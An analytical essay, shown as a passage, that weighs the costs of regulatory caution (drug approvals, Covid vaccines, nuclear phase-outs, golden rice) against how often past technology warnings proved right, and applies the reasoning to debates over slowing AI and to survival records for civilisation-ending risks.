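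Beta-blockers as a class did prove valuable. In 1981 a large Norwegian trial showed that one of them, timolol, greatly reduced deaths among heart attack survivors, and the FDA approved it for that use later that year. For most of the 1970s, nobody had strong evidence that beta-blockers prevented such deaths. Critics have blamed the FDA for tens of thousands of deaths during that decade, when Europeans were already using such drugs. The agency could have allowed their use sooner, but it could not have known how many lives that would save.

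### Vioxx and other drugs that passed

Heart drugs that seem likely to work can also kill. In the 1980s American doctors gave encainide and flecainide to many people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs made the heartbeat more regular, so doctors assumed that they saved lives, and requiring a placebo trial before approval would have looked like needless delay. When researchers ran such a trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

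Vioxx, the painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004, had gone through the full American approval procedure, with a fast six-month review. A trial published in 2000 found that patients taking it had four or five times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected its users from heart attacks. The FDA added a warning in 2002, and Merck kept selling Vioxx for two more years. Under the approval rule, B was fairly small, because other painkillers existed and the main advantage of Vioxx was that it caused fewer ulcers. H was large, because some 20 million Americans took it. A longer review before approval might not have found the danger, but a compulsory trial after the 2000 result probably would have.

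The best evidence on speed comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the faster reviews were worth $5–19 billion to consumers and saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It puts the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety at no more than 56,000 years of life, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate that Vioxx caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease. If only a tenth of those patients died, losing ten years each, the loss from Vioxx alone was 88,000 years of life. The faster reviews may still have done more good than harm, particularly since the FDA might have approved Vioxx after a slower review anyway, but the net benefit is much less certain than the paper's estimates suggest.

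### How strict should a trial be?

Regulators usually require a trial result so strong that a useless drug would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of producing it. They apply this standard to nearly every disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argue that the standard should depend on how severe the disease is.

In an earlier version under the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) choose the size and strictness of a trial to minimise

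expected loss = ½[N·c1·α + N·c2·β + n(c1 + γ·N·c2)].

N is the number of patients with the disease, α is the chance of approving a useless drug, and β is the chance of rejecting an effective one. c1 and c2 are the harms per patient from these two errors, respectively, and the ½ comes from assuming that half of the drugs tested work. The last term is the harm done by the trial itself. Each of the n patients in the treatment group may be taking something useless and toxic, and each additional patient delays an effective drug for everyone else. The constant γ sets how much harm that delay does. Using American health statistics, the paper sets c1 at 0.07 for every drug, on a scale where death is 1, and c2 at the average severity of the disease.

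| Disease | Severity (c2) | Best chance of approving a useless drug (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

By this calculation, the usual 2.5 per cent threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where a dying patient has little to lose from a drug that fails, and too lax for prostate cancer. Isakov and colleagues' published ranges, 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, support much the same conclusion.

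However, the high figures depend on the generous assumption that an effective drug is a cure, because the model sets c2, the harm to patients from rejecting an effective drug, equal to the full severity of the disease. Many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. If an effective drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, c2 would be 0.07. For a form of pneumonia with that severity and a similar number of patients, the model gives 4.5 per cent, much closer to the usual standard.

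The assumption that half of the drugs work also matters. If only 20 of every 100 candidates worked, regulators using a threshold of 27.9 per cent would approve nearly all of those 20 and about 22 of the 80 useless ones. More than half of the approved drugs would do nothing for the disease, and patients and doctors would have trouble telling which. The two objections defeat the case for a very lax standard, but not the argument for matching the standard to the disease.

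### Covid-19 vaccines

Pfizer asked the FDA to authorise its Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the agency authorised it on 11 December, nine days after Britain did. About 40,000 Americans died of Covid during those three weeks. Critics faulted the agency for the wait, and for having earlier asked companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose.

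An authorisation in November would not have saved most of those 40,000 people, because doses were scarce and protection takes weeks to develop. By the end of December the states had received more than 12 million doses but given fewer than 3 million, so the FDA was no longer the main obstacle. Still, nursing-home residents were among the first to be offered the vaccine, and more than 5,000 of them were dying each week. Vaccinating them three weeks earlier could have saved thousands of lives.

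Supporters of two months of follow-up argued that most serious vaccine reactions appear within that time, and that millions of healthy people would refuse a vaccine they thought officials had rushed. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after testing it on 76 people. The vaccine later performed well in a large trial, but in early 2021 about six in ten Russians told pollsters they did not want it. Russians had other reasons to distrust their government, so this is only weak evidence that haste reduces uptake.

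Approval was extremely fast compared with the usual development time of many years, and Mulligan finds that the speed had unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy. He also points out a harm of delay that regulators tend to overlook. People waiting for an approved treatment turn to remedies outside the FDA's control, which may be neither safe nor effective.

A separate dispute concerned human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for participants to catch the disease by chance. In March 2020 several scholars proposed challenge trials of Covid vaccines, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part. If the risk of death for a healthy person in their twenties was about 1 in 10,000, a trial with 100 volunteers would cause 0.01 deaths on average. Introducing a good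 vaccine even one day sooner would have saved far more lives than that. Opponents replied that there was no reliable treatment for volunteers who became very ill, that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, and that results from healthy young people might not apply to the old.

The volunteers' consent answers much of the ethical objection, but challenge trials probably would not have saved much time. Researchers first had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. Britain announced a challenge trial in October 2020 and infected the first volunteers the following March, when several vaccines were already in use. None of the 36 volunteers became seriously ill. Pfizer's ordinary trial had taken only about fifteen weeks to produce its first result, because the virus was spreading so fast among its 43,000 participants. Challenge trials would probably save more time against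 a disease that fewer people catch.

### What nuclear power prevented

The harm from restraining nuclear power depends mostly on what people burned instead. Kharecha and Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* uses the following European estimates, which cover accidents and air pollution. A large reactor produces roughly seven terawatt-hours a year.

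| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 (range 7.15 to 114) |
| Natural gas | 2.82 (range 0.7 to 11.2) |
| Nuclear | 0.074 |

Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. They assumed that without nuclear power every country would have burned fossil fuel instead, about 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas. They chose mostly coal because coal plants resemble nuclear plants in size, cost and hours of operation.

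The total depends heavily on which fuel would have been used instead of nuclear power. If it had all been gas, the same death rates would give about 180,000 deaths prevented, a tenth as many. The number of deaths that nuclear power caused is also uncertain. Kharecha and Hansen note that a United Nations committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl, while one projection puts cancer deaths across Europe at about 16,000 by 2065, which is still far fewer than either estimate of the deaths prevented.

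All of this concerns reactors that utilities built, so it does not measure the cost of regulation. Most of those reactors operated under strict safety rules, so their low death rate does not show how safe they would have been under laxer ones. The Chernobyl reactor lacked the strong containment building that Western regulators required.

### Why Americans stopped building reactors

Yglesias blames the activists of the 1970s, and argues in his Slow Boring essay that other countries could have followed France, which gets most of its electricity from reactors. By the death rates above, each large reactor that a utility cancelled in favour of coal led to about 200 deaths a year, and each one cancelled in favour of gas led to about 20. If regulation alone had stopped 80 of the reactors that Kratsios counted as planned or on order in 1972, and coal had replaced them all, the toll would be about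 16,000 deaths a year.

Besides regulation, slower growth in demand and higher interest rates discouraged utilities from building reactors. Before 1973 American demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in a decade, and utilities ordered reactors accordingly. After the oil crisis growth fell to less than half that rate. Interest rates then rose above 10 per cent, which is ruinous for a plant that takes ten years to build and earns nothing until it is finished. Utilities cancelled many reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to stricter rules, and they also cancelled coal plants.

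Construction costs also rose for several reasons. A 2020 study of American reactors by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Changing safety rules caused some of these expenses by forcing builders to redo finished work, and poor management caused others. South Korea also regulates reactors, but it reduced its costs for many years by building the same few designs repeatedly. If American rules stopped a quarter of the 80 reactors, the estimated toll falls to 4,000 deaths a year, or 400 if gas was burned instead. Nobody knows the true share, but even these lower figures are serious.

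Germany provides a clearer test because it closed reactors it had already built, so construction costs and demand forecasts played little part. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany shut ten of its seventeen reactors by the end of 2017, and the last three closed in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used hourly records of electricity production, demand, prices and weather to predict how much each power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

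Wind and solar capacity grew quickly between 2010 and 2017, and in the model, output from German coal plants would have fallen if the reactors had kept running. Instead, it stayed roughly constant. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, a report on the study. The working paper put the total cost of the phase-out at $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from these deaths. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

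The phase-out also removed the risk of an accident at the closed reactors. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and four, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, had melted down and released large amounts of radiation. At that rate, ten reactors have about a 0.27 per cent chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, closing the ten reactors would avoid an expected loss of about €1.3 billion a year, less than half the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost. The phase-out therefore looks like a costly mistake, unless German reactors were much more dangerous than average or a German accident would have cost far more than that.

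### Golden rice

Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists announced the first version in 2000. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court there revoked the approval in 2024.

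In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing golden rice. They assumed that farmers could have begun growing it in 2002 and that enough families would have eaten it. The first assumption is doubtful because the original rice contained little beta-carotene, a much richer version appeared only in 2005, and one leading variety later yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials. Opponents and regulators caused part of the delay, and breeding problems caused the rest. If each caused half, caution accounts for about 700,000 of the lost years, provided the second assumption holds. Vitamin A capsules were also reaching many of the same children, which reduces the figure further. The remaining loss is still hard to justify, since nobody has shown that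 the rice is dangerous to eat.

### Does slowing AI cost lives?

Given these cases, Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" is plausible. If AI will find cures, delaying it means some people will die waiting for them. But whether a delay causes more deaths than it prevents depends on how many lives the delayed benefits would have saved and how much the delay reduces the risk of disaster.

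About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, so that 3 million more people would die if it were delayed by a year. If a disaster caused by AI would kill 10 million people, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 30 percentage points, which is hardly credible. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, a reduction of about 0.04 percentage points is enough. The 5 per cent is invented, but changing it to 1 or 20 per cent affects the result much less than changing the size of the disaster. More elaborate models of how long to delay still require estimates of both quantities.

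The benefits of AI may also arrive more slowly than its advocates expect. Even if an AI designs a drug in a day, researchers still have to test it on people, and hospitals and governments then have to deliver it. If the trials take eight years and building the factory takes two, a year's delay in the AI postpones the cure by a full year only if the AI was the last thing missing. Slowing the most powerful general systems also doesn't necessarily slow the narrower ones that read scans or model proteins. Andreessen ignores these differences because he makes his claim about any slowing of AI.

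Waiting might not reduce the risk at all. A drug trial produces an answer, but if nobody did safety research during a pause in AI development, people might know no more at the end and fewer lives might have been saved. A pause could even increase the danger if less careful developers used the time to catch up. Advocates of delay should therefore say what people would learn or build in the meantime, just as advocates of speed should say which deaths it would prevent.

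## How often past warnings proved right

Some advocates of fast development also argue that people have feared every new technology and have nearly always been wrong, so a warning about the next one deserves little attention.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, cited past objections to new technology in a Toronto debate on 22 June 2023, where he opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). He mentioned Socrates' view that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and a belief that train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When his opponent Yoshua Bengio said that AI was different because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun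 has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is no more worried now.

### The Pessimists Archive

During the debate LeCun recommended Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about the dangers of new inventions. The site presents "looking back at fear of the old" as the best cure for fear of the new, and thanks its supporters for defending technological progress.

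The podcast host Jason Feifer gives some of the best examples of past warnings about technology. In 1890 a medical journal reported that Philadelphia had banned phonographs from a park because they might injure people's ears. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa worried that mothers would let machines sing their babies to sleep. Doctors warned women that novels could drive them mad and that bicycles could displace the womb. After years of reading such warnings with his collaborator Louis Anslow, Feifer concluded in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (2018) that the impact of an innovation "is almost never as bad as predicted".

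Anslow still runs Pessimists Archive and often draws parallels with AI. In June 2026 the project compared the alarm over Mythos, an AI model that finds flaws in software, with the alarm over SATAN, a 1990s program that did something similar.

Some of these stories help in judging new warnings. Feifer points out that cab drivers mocked the first umbrellas in England because the drivers earned most when it rained, and that the dairy industry attacked margarine. A warning from a competitor deserves extra suspicion. But Feifer and Anslow also draw a conclusion about warnings in general, which their collection of stories cannot support.

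### Lists of fears that failed

Feifer says that he and Anslow studied "innovations now taken for granted". Their collection therefore risks survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that came through a selection. People rarely take an invention for granted if it turned out to be intolerable. Anyone who warned passengers against hydrogen airships was right, but the collection would leave that warning out because nobody now crosses the Atlantic in one. It would also leave out Henderson's prediction about leaded petrol. Adding more clippings chosen in the same way would not show how often such fears come true.

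Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, a reply to LeCun after the debate, points to experts who were sure their inventions were safe until people died. Such a list is just as easy to make as the Archive's, and it has the same defect.

Some of the fears on these lists have not clearly been proved wrong. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column by the Irish journalist Marie Boran, makes fun of "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume all life, and of Alan Turing's remark that we should expect machines to take control. But nobody has built such self-copying machines, and Turing was talking about computers far more capable than those of his day. Warnings like these can't be tested until someone builds the technology they describe. Anslow, writing in Freethink, similarly criticizes officials because their warnings about video games "were never proven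 true", but that does not mean the warnings were proved false.

Even the warning about the phonograph looks a little more reasonable today. The machines of 1890 did not harm the hearing of people in a park, but the World Health Organization now estimates that over a billion young people risk hearing loss from loud music, much of it played through headphones.

### What one example is worth

The blogger Scott Alexander has criticised the argument that AI won't be dangerous because people once wrongly thought coffee was. LeCun has made this comparison, according to the pseudonymous blogger algon33. Alexander replied that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, and asked why AI should resemble coffee more than those. He thinks an example that someone went looking for is almost no evidence.

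Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows why. In its odds form it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one view is true, divided by its probability if the rival view is true.

Suppose someone considers two views of history equally likely. On the first, 90 per cent of past warnings about technology were false, and on the second, 30 per cent were. She then learns that the warning about coffee was false. If a researcher drew that case at random from all past warnings, a false warning is three times as likely on the first view (0.9/0.3 = 3), so the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of that view. Her estimate of the chance that the next warning will be false should rise from 60 to 75 per cent.

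But if an advocate searched for a false warning, the strength of the example as evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed on each view. With 100 past warnings to choose from, the chance of finding no false ones on the second view is 0.7^100, or practically zero. The search would almost certainly succeed on either view, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. Ten examples chosen this way are hardly stronger evidence than one, because either history would almost certainly contain ten.

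Alexander admits that people on his own side of the AI debate do the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had considered this a good warning against overconfidence, until he noticed that it had the same form as the coffee argument. Rutherford's mistake shows very little about whether superintelligence is possible. Such an example refutes only people who claim to be certain, and few people do.

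### Mazur's 31 warnings

To learn how often warnings are right, someone has to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this when he examined 31 public warnings about health, on subjects such as DDT, fluoride in water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. He took them from Edward Lawless's 1977 book, which described controversies between 1948 and 1971, so he could judge them with decades of extra evidence.

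He found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published his book. That is 58 per cent, far more than "almost never". Even if the 31 cases were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent. They were not random, because Lawless was looking for controversies, which left out warnings that everyone accepted at once or that everyone ignored.

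Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true, and found that the best was its source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares.

The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it proved right. Boran cites research by George Gaskell, of the London School of Economics, who found that media coverage predicted public fear better than the actual risk did. These findings are consistent, because heavy coverage can explain why people are afraid without showing whether they should be. Neither finding supports dismissing a warning because journalists have exaggerated it.

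These signs are less reliable than they look. Mazur found them in the same 31 cases he used to test them, and with so few cases, changing a handful of verdicts could alter the pattern. Rachel Carson was also an important exception. Her book *Silent Spring* did most to turn the public against DDT, but she wrote it as a journalist and citizen rather than as a researcher at a scientific institution.

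The evidence on AI warnings is mixed. Boran concedes that the loudest alarms now come from the people who build AI, which she considers a new development worth watching. By Mazur's test, warnings from scientists deserve the most weight. But a forecast about systems that do not exist yet is not a report of ordinary research, and it comes amid many other worries about technology.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

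*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in a 2013 European Environment Agency volume, examines the complaint that regulators often act against dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They report that only four were real regulatory false positives.

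To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. First, regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, by a ban, a restriction or at least a compulsory label. Second, later evidence showed with "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose the risk originally suspected. The researchers relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then on national ones, then on journal articles. If expert panels disagreed, they usually did not count the case as a false alarm.

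Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
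| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

The first row is embarrassing for the critics of regulation, who had listed the ozone hole and passive smoking as imaginary dangers. But Hansen and Tickner's count cannot support their further conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that regulators ignored. They began with complaints about regulation, not a sample of all regulations, and they did not count the ignored dangers in the same way.

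The result also depends heavily on the 32 unresolved cases. If we set aside the 24 cases in the three middle groups, 64 remain. False positives make up 6 per cent of those if every unresolved danger is real, and 56 per cent if none is. Hansen and Tickner in effect assume that all of them are real. Their standard for safety is very hard to meet. They mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Anslow makes the opposite assumption when he treats an unproven warning about video games as a mistake.

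Leaving out the unregulated alarms makes sense in a study of regulation, but a study of warnings should include them. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, and it led many British parents to leave their children unvaccinated even though no government restricted the vaccine. Other alarms in this group were true, including one that Hansen and Tickner also list here, about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

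"The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms: Lessons Learned", which reviews 88 alleged false alarms, is inconsistent about which harms it considers. It rejects the claim that nuclear power was a false alarm partly because reactors are expensive and produce waste, whatever the danger to people living nearby. Yet it accepts food irradiation as a false alarm after considering only the people who eat the food, although it could not rule out dangers to the workers. It also does not weigh the deaths from coal that utilities burned instead of uranium. Most of the losses from caution, such as deaths while a good drug awaits approval, do not appear among the 88 cases.

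### The four they accepted

Only two of the four false positives involved fear of a technology. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not operate in people. American regulators stopped approving irradiated food in the late 1960s, after animals that ate it had fewer surviving young. A World Health Organization review found the food safe in 1981. One of the other two false positives concerned southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease. In 1971 the government encouraged farmers to plant more maize because it expected another terrible harvest, but the disease did much less damage when it returned.

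Swine flu was also a natural danger, and the mistaken precaution was a new vaccine. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. By December about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and officials suspended the programme because it seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, in one person in every 100,000 to 200,000. They had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

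Ford's decision turned out to be wrong, but it may still have been reasonable. At the rates reported in December, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused at most 2,000 cases of the nerve disease and about 110 deaths. The fairly mild flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans. If the vaccine could prevent half of a similar toll, giving it to everyone would save lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 1 in 150. One government adviser suggested a better option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. But officials thought they could not distribute it in time, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks.

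Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch a false positive quickly. Regulators did so with swine flu, but the saccharin warning stayed on American products until 2000, 23 years after they first required it. About fifteen years also passed between the withdrawal of approval for irradiated bacon and the approval of irradiated spices.

### How independent are the two counts?

Hansen and Tickner name Mazur's book among their main sources but credit him with only seven of their 88 cases. The actual overlap is larger. Both studies include DDT, fluoride and the sweetener cyclamate, which Hansen and Tickner credit to other authors, and their corn blight case comes from a book by Lawless that Mazur also used. Because the studies cover some of the same events, their results are not independent evidence.

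The reviews do not always agree on the cases they share. In 1959 American officials warned that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that might cause cancer. The review in Resources describes this as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner call it unresolved. The facts are the same, but a study that must classify each warning as right or wrong will count more false alarms than one that allows "not yet known".

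### What later evidence changes

Hansen and Tickner's evidence runs to about 2011, and some of the unresolved cases look clearer now. They noted that most studies had found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, but that a few small ones suggested a slight increase after ten years of use. In 2024 a review of 63 studies, commissioned by the World Health Organization, found no increase, even among people who had used mobile phones for ten years or more. Belgium had banned the sale of phones designed for young children, so the mobile phone warning probably now meets Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false positive, at least in Belgium.

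Genetically modified food is a more important change. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that the modified crops on sale were less safe to eat than ordinary ones. Europe restricted them partly because of health fears. Effects on wildlife and farming are a separate matter, but on food safety this case now looks like a fifth or sixth false positive, and golden rice suggests it may have been a harmful one.

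In other cases, later evidence has instead strengthened the warning. Hansen and Tickner listed the link between mad cow disease and its human form as unresolved, but scientists now generally accept it. The human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain. Hansen and Tickner also left open whether Teflon harms health. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical that manufacturers long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans. This finding mainly concerns factory workers and people with polluted drinking water, not people who own non-stick pans.

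The warning about breast implants is harder to classify, because it was wrong about the disease but implants did pose a different serious danger. Regulators restricted silicone implants in the 1990s because of a suspected link to diseases of the immune system, but large studies did not confirm the link. Doctors later discovered that some implants, mostly those with a textured surface, can cause a rare lymphoma.

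Hansen and Tickner's classification of the flavouring MSG as a real risk also looks doubtful, because controlled trials have found at most mild, brief symptoms in some people who take a large dose without food. Overall, the later evidence raises the number of false positives from four to perhaps six, which is still a small share of the 88 cases. But it also shows that unresolved cases are not usually real dangers awaiting proof.

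### Warnings that were half right

Mazur could give yes-or-no verdicts because nearly everyone agrees that cancer is bad. Warnings about society are harder to score. In 2025 algon33 argued that many people who were mocked for such warnings had correctly predicted the change they feared. Writing did make people memorise less, and machines did put textile workers out of work. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed rebellion, and some revolutionaries did meet in them.

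In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun recalls the Church's fear that the printing press would destroy society and adds, "And it did." He says that printing led to Protestantism and a couple of centuries of religious wars, but also to the Enlightenment, science and democracy, and that its overall effect was good. The Thirty Years' War alone killed several million people, though printing was at most one of its causes. LeCun's example is therefore a warning that came true, and he can call it mistaken only by weighing the benefits to later generations against the losses of those who lived through the wars.

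Such a warning contains three claims: that a change will happen, that the change is bad, and that the harm will outweigh the benefits. The Church was right that a change would happen. Catholics and Protestants would disagree about whether it was bad, and few people now think the harm outweighed the benefits. algon33 concedes that the people who gave the warnings missed most of the benefits and got many details wrong, and he thinks that books, looms and coffee houses were worth having. He adds that this judgement rests on modern values, which those people might not share.

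His evidence is sometimes thin. He says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which is far from established, and revolutions had many causes besides coffee houses. He also chose his examples from the arguments he was answering, so they cannot show how often social warnings come true. But they do show that many warnings listed as foolish fears would count as correct if the compiler judged whether the predicted change happened, rather than how things turned out in the end.

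### How large the harm would be

The base rate here is the share of past warnings that proved right, and it gives every warning the same weight. In Hansen and Tickner's list, global warming counts as one case, the same as a claim that second-hand smoke damages hearing.

But as with delaying a drug or AI, the right response depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a precaution would cause 1,000 deaths and would completely prevent the harm if the warning is true. Mazur's 58 per cent would not be enough to justify the precaution if the harm were 1,500 deaths, but if it were a million, the precaution would be worthwhile even if 95 per cent of warnings were false.

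Ng thinks the precautions agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference were a good idea, because an escaped germ could cause a pandemic that no government could switch off. The fear of ordinary gene-splicing later proved unfounded, but Ng judges the decision by what was at stake at the time. He rejects the same treatment for AI because he sees no realistic way for it to escape human control, and because governments could order companies to shut down their servers. Those are claims about how AI works, so counting old warnings about sweeteners and weedkillers does little to test them.

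Most of the hazards studied by Mazur and by Hansen and Tickner could at worst have harmed many people, and others would have survived to record the harm. But if a warning of human extinction proved right, nobody would be left to record it.

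## What a record of survival can and cannot show

No technology has yet destroyed civilisation. Advocates of fast development can fairly count this in their favour, since such a record would be unlikely if invention were very dangerous. How reassuring the record is depends on how many comparable risks people have taken, and on whether anyone would have survived a failure to observe it.

### Three hundred technologies without a disaster

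After n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk of failure per trial is below about 3/n. The same limit applies to rare side effects when a drug is tested on n patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends also asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm.

Suppose people have introduced 300 major technologies, each with the same independent chance r of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^300, which is about 5 per cent when r is 1 per cent. Survival so far is therefore strong evidence against a risk much above 1 per cent per technology, but not against a smaller one. Even a 1 per cent risk is large if people keep inventing, because the chance of surviving the next 100 technologies would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving the next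 300 would be about 5 per cent.

However, 1 per cent is an upper limit, not the best estimate. When a side effect appears only after the trials, drug regulators use the 3/n rule to label its frequency, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make the side effect look more common than it is. One standard way to get a middle estimate is to start by treating every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 300 successes, this gives a 1 in 302 chance that the next technology ends civilisation, and about a 50 per cent chance that one of the next 300 does. Someone who started out thinking large risks were very unlikely would get much lower figures.

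The number 300 is also arbitrary. The United States has issued more than 12 million patents, and if each counts as a trial, the upper limit is about 1 in 4 million. But most patented inventions could not have destroyed civilisation, so their harmlessness is no evidence about the ones that could. If only nuclear weapons, engineered germs and ozone-destroying chemicals count, n is 3 and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent, which rules out very little.

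The trials are also not independent. The same governments and armies control many dangerous technologies, so one bad decision or one war could turn several successes into failures at once. Technologies can also become more dangerous in combination. Long-range rockets were not very destructive with ordinary explosives, and the first atomic bombs had to be delivered by slow aircraft, but combining them produced missiles that can destroy a distant city within half an hour.

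Many of the trials are also unfinished. Nuclear weapons would be among the 300 successes, although thousands of them still exist. If each year since 1945 is a separate trial, there have been 81 trials without a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation, which puts the upper limit on the annual risk at about 3.7 per cent. At that rate, the chance of surviving another 81 years would be only about 5 per cent.

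### Losses that end the series

Imagine two games in which a player's wealth grows by 10 per cent in most rounds. In the milder game, the player has a 1 per cent chance each round of losing half of it instead. In the harsher game, the player has a 1 per cent chance each round of losing everything, which ends the game.

Over 100 rounds, a player of the milder game will have about one bad round on average, and a player with exactly one still ends up with more than 6,000 times the original stake. Both games have an excellent expected value, but in the harsher one 63 players out of 100 end up with nothing. Its average result is still about 5,000 times the stake, because each of the other 37 finishes with nearly 14,000 times the stake.

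Medicine and industry have mostly taken risks that society as a whole could survive if they went badly. Repeated success with those risks is a poor reason to start taking ones that society might not survive.

D'Alembert's distinction between the state and the citizen applies even more strongly to technologies that could end civilisation. Humanity as a whole is then in the citizen's position, with no larger group to absorb the loss.

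Such a risk may still be acceptable if it is small enough. With 6 billion people alive, a one-in-a-trillion yearly risk of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth amounts to an average of 0.006 deaths a year, far fewer than almost any industry causes. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects to calling that risk "reassuringly small", but the objection has force mainly if one also counts all the future generations who would never live.

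### The anthropic shadow

A record of survival may also be misleading because people can only find traces of disasters that some of their ancestors survived. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the histories that people cannot observe for this reason the anthropic shadow. They argue that this observation selection effect leads people to systematically underestimate how often catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions happen.

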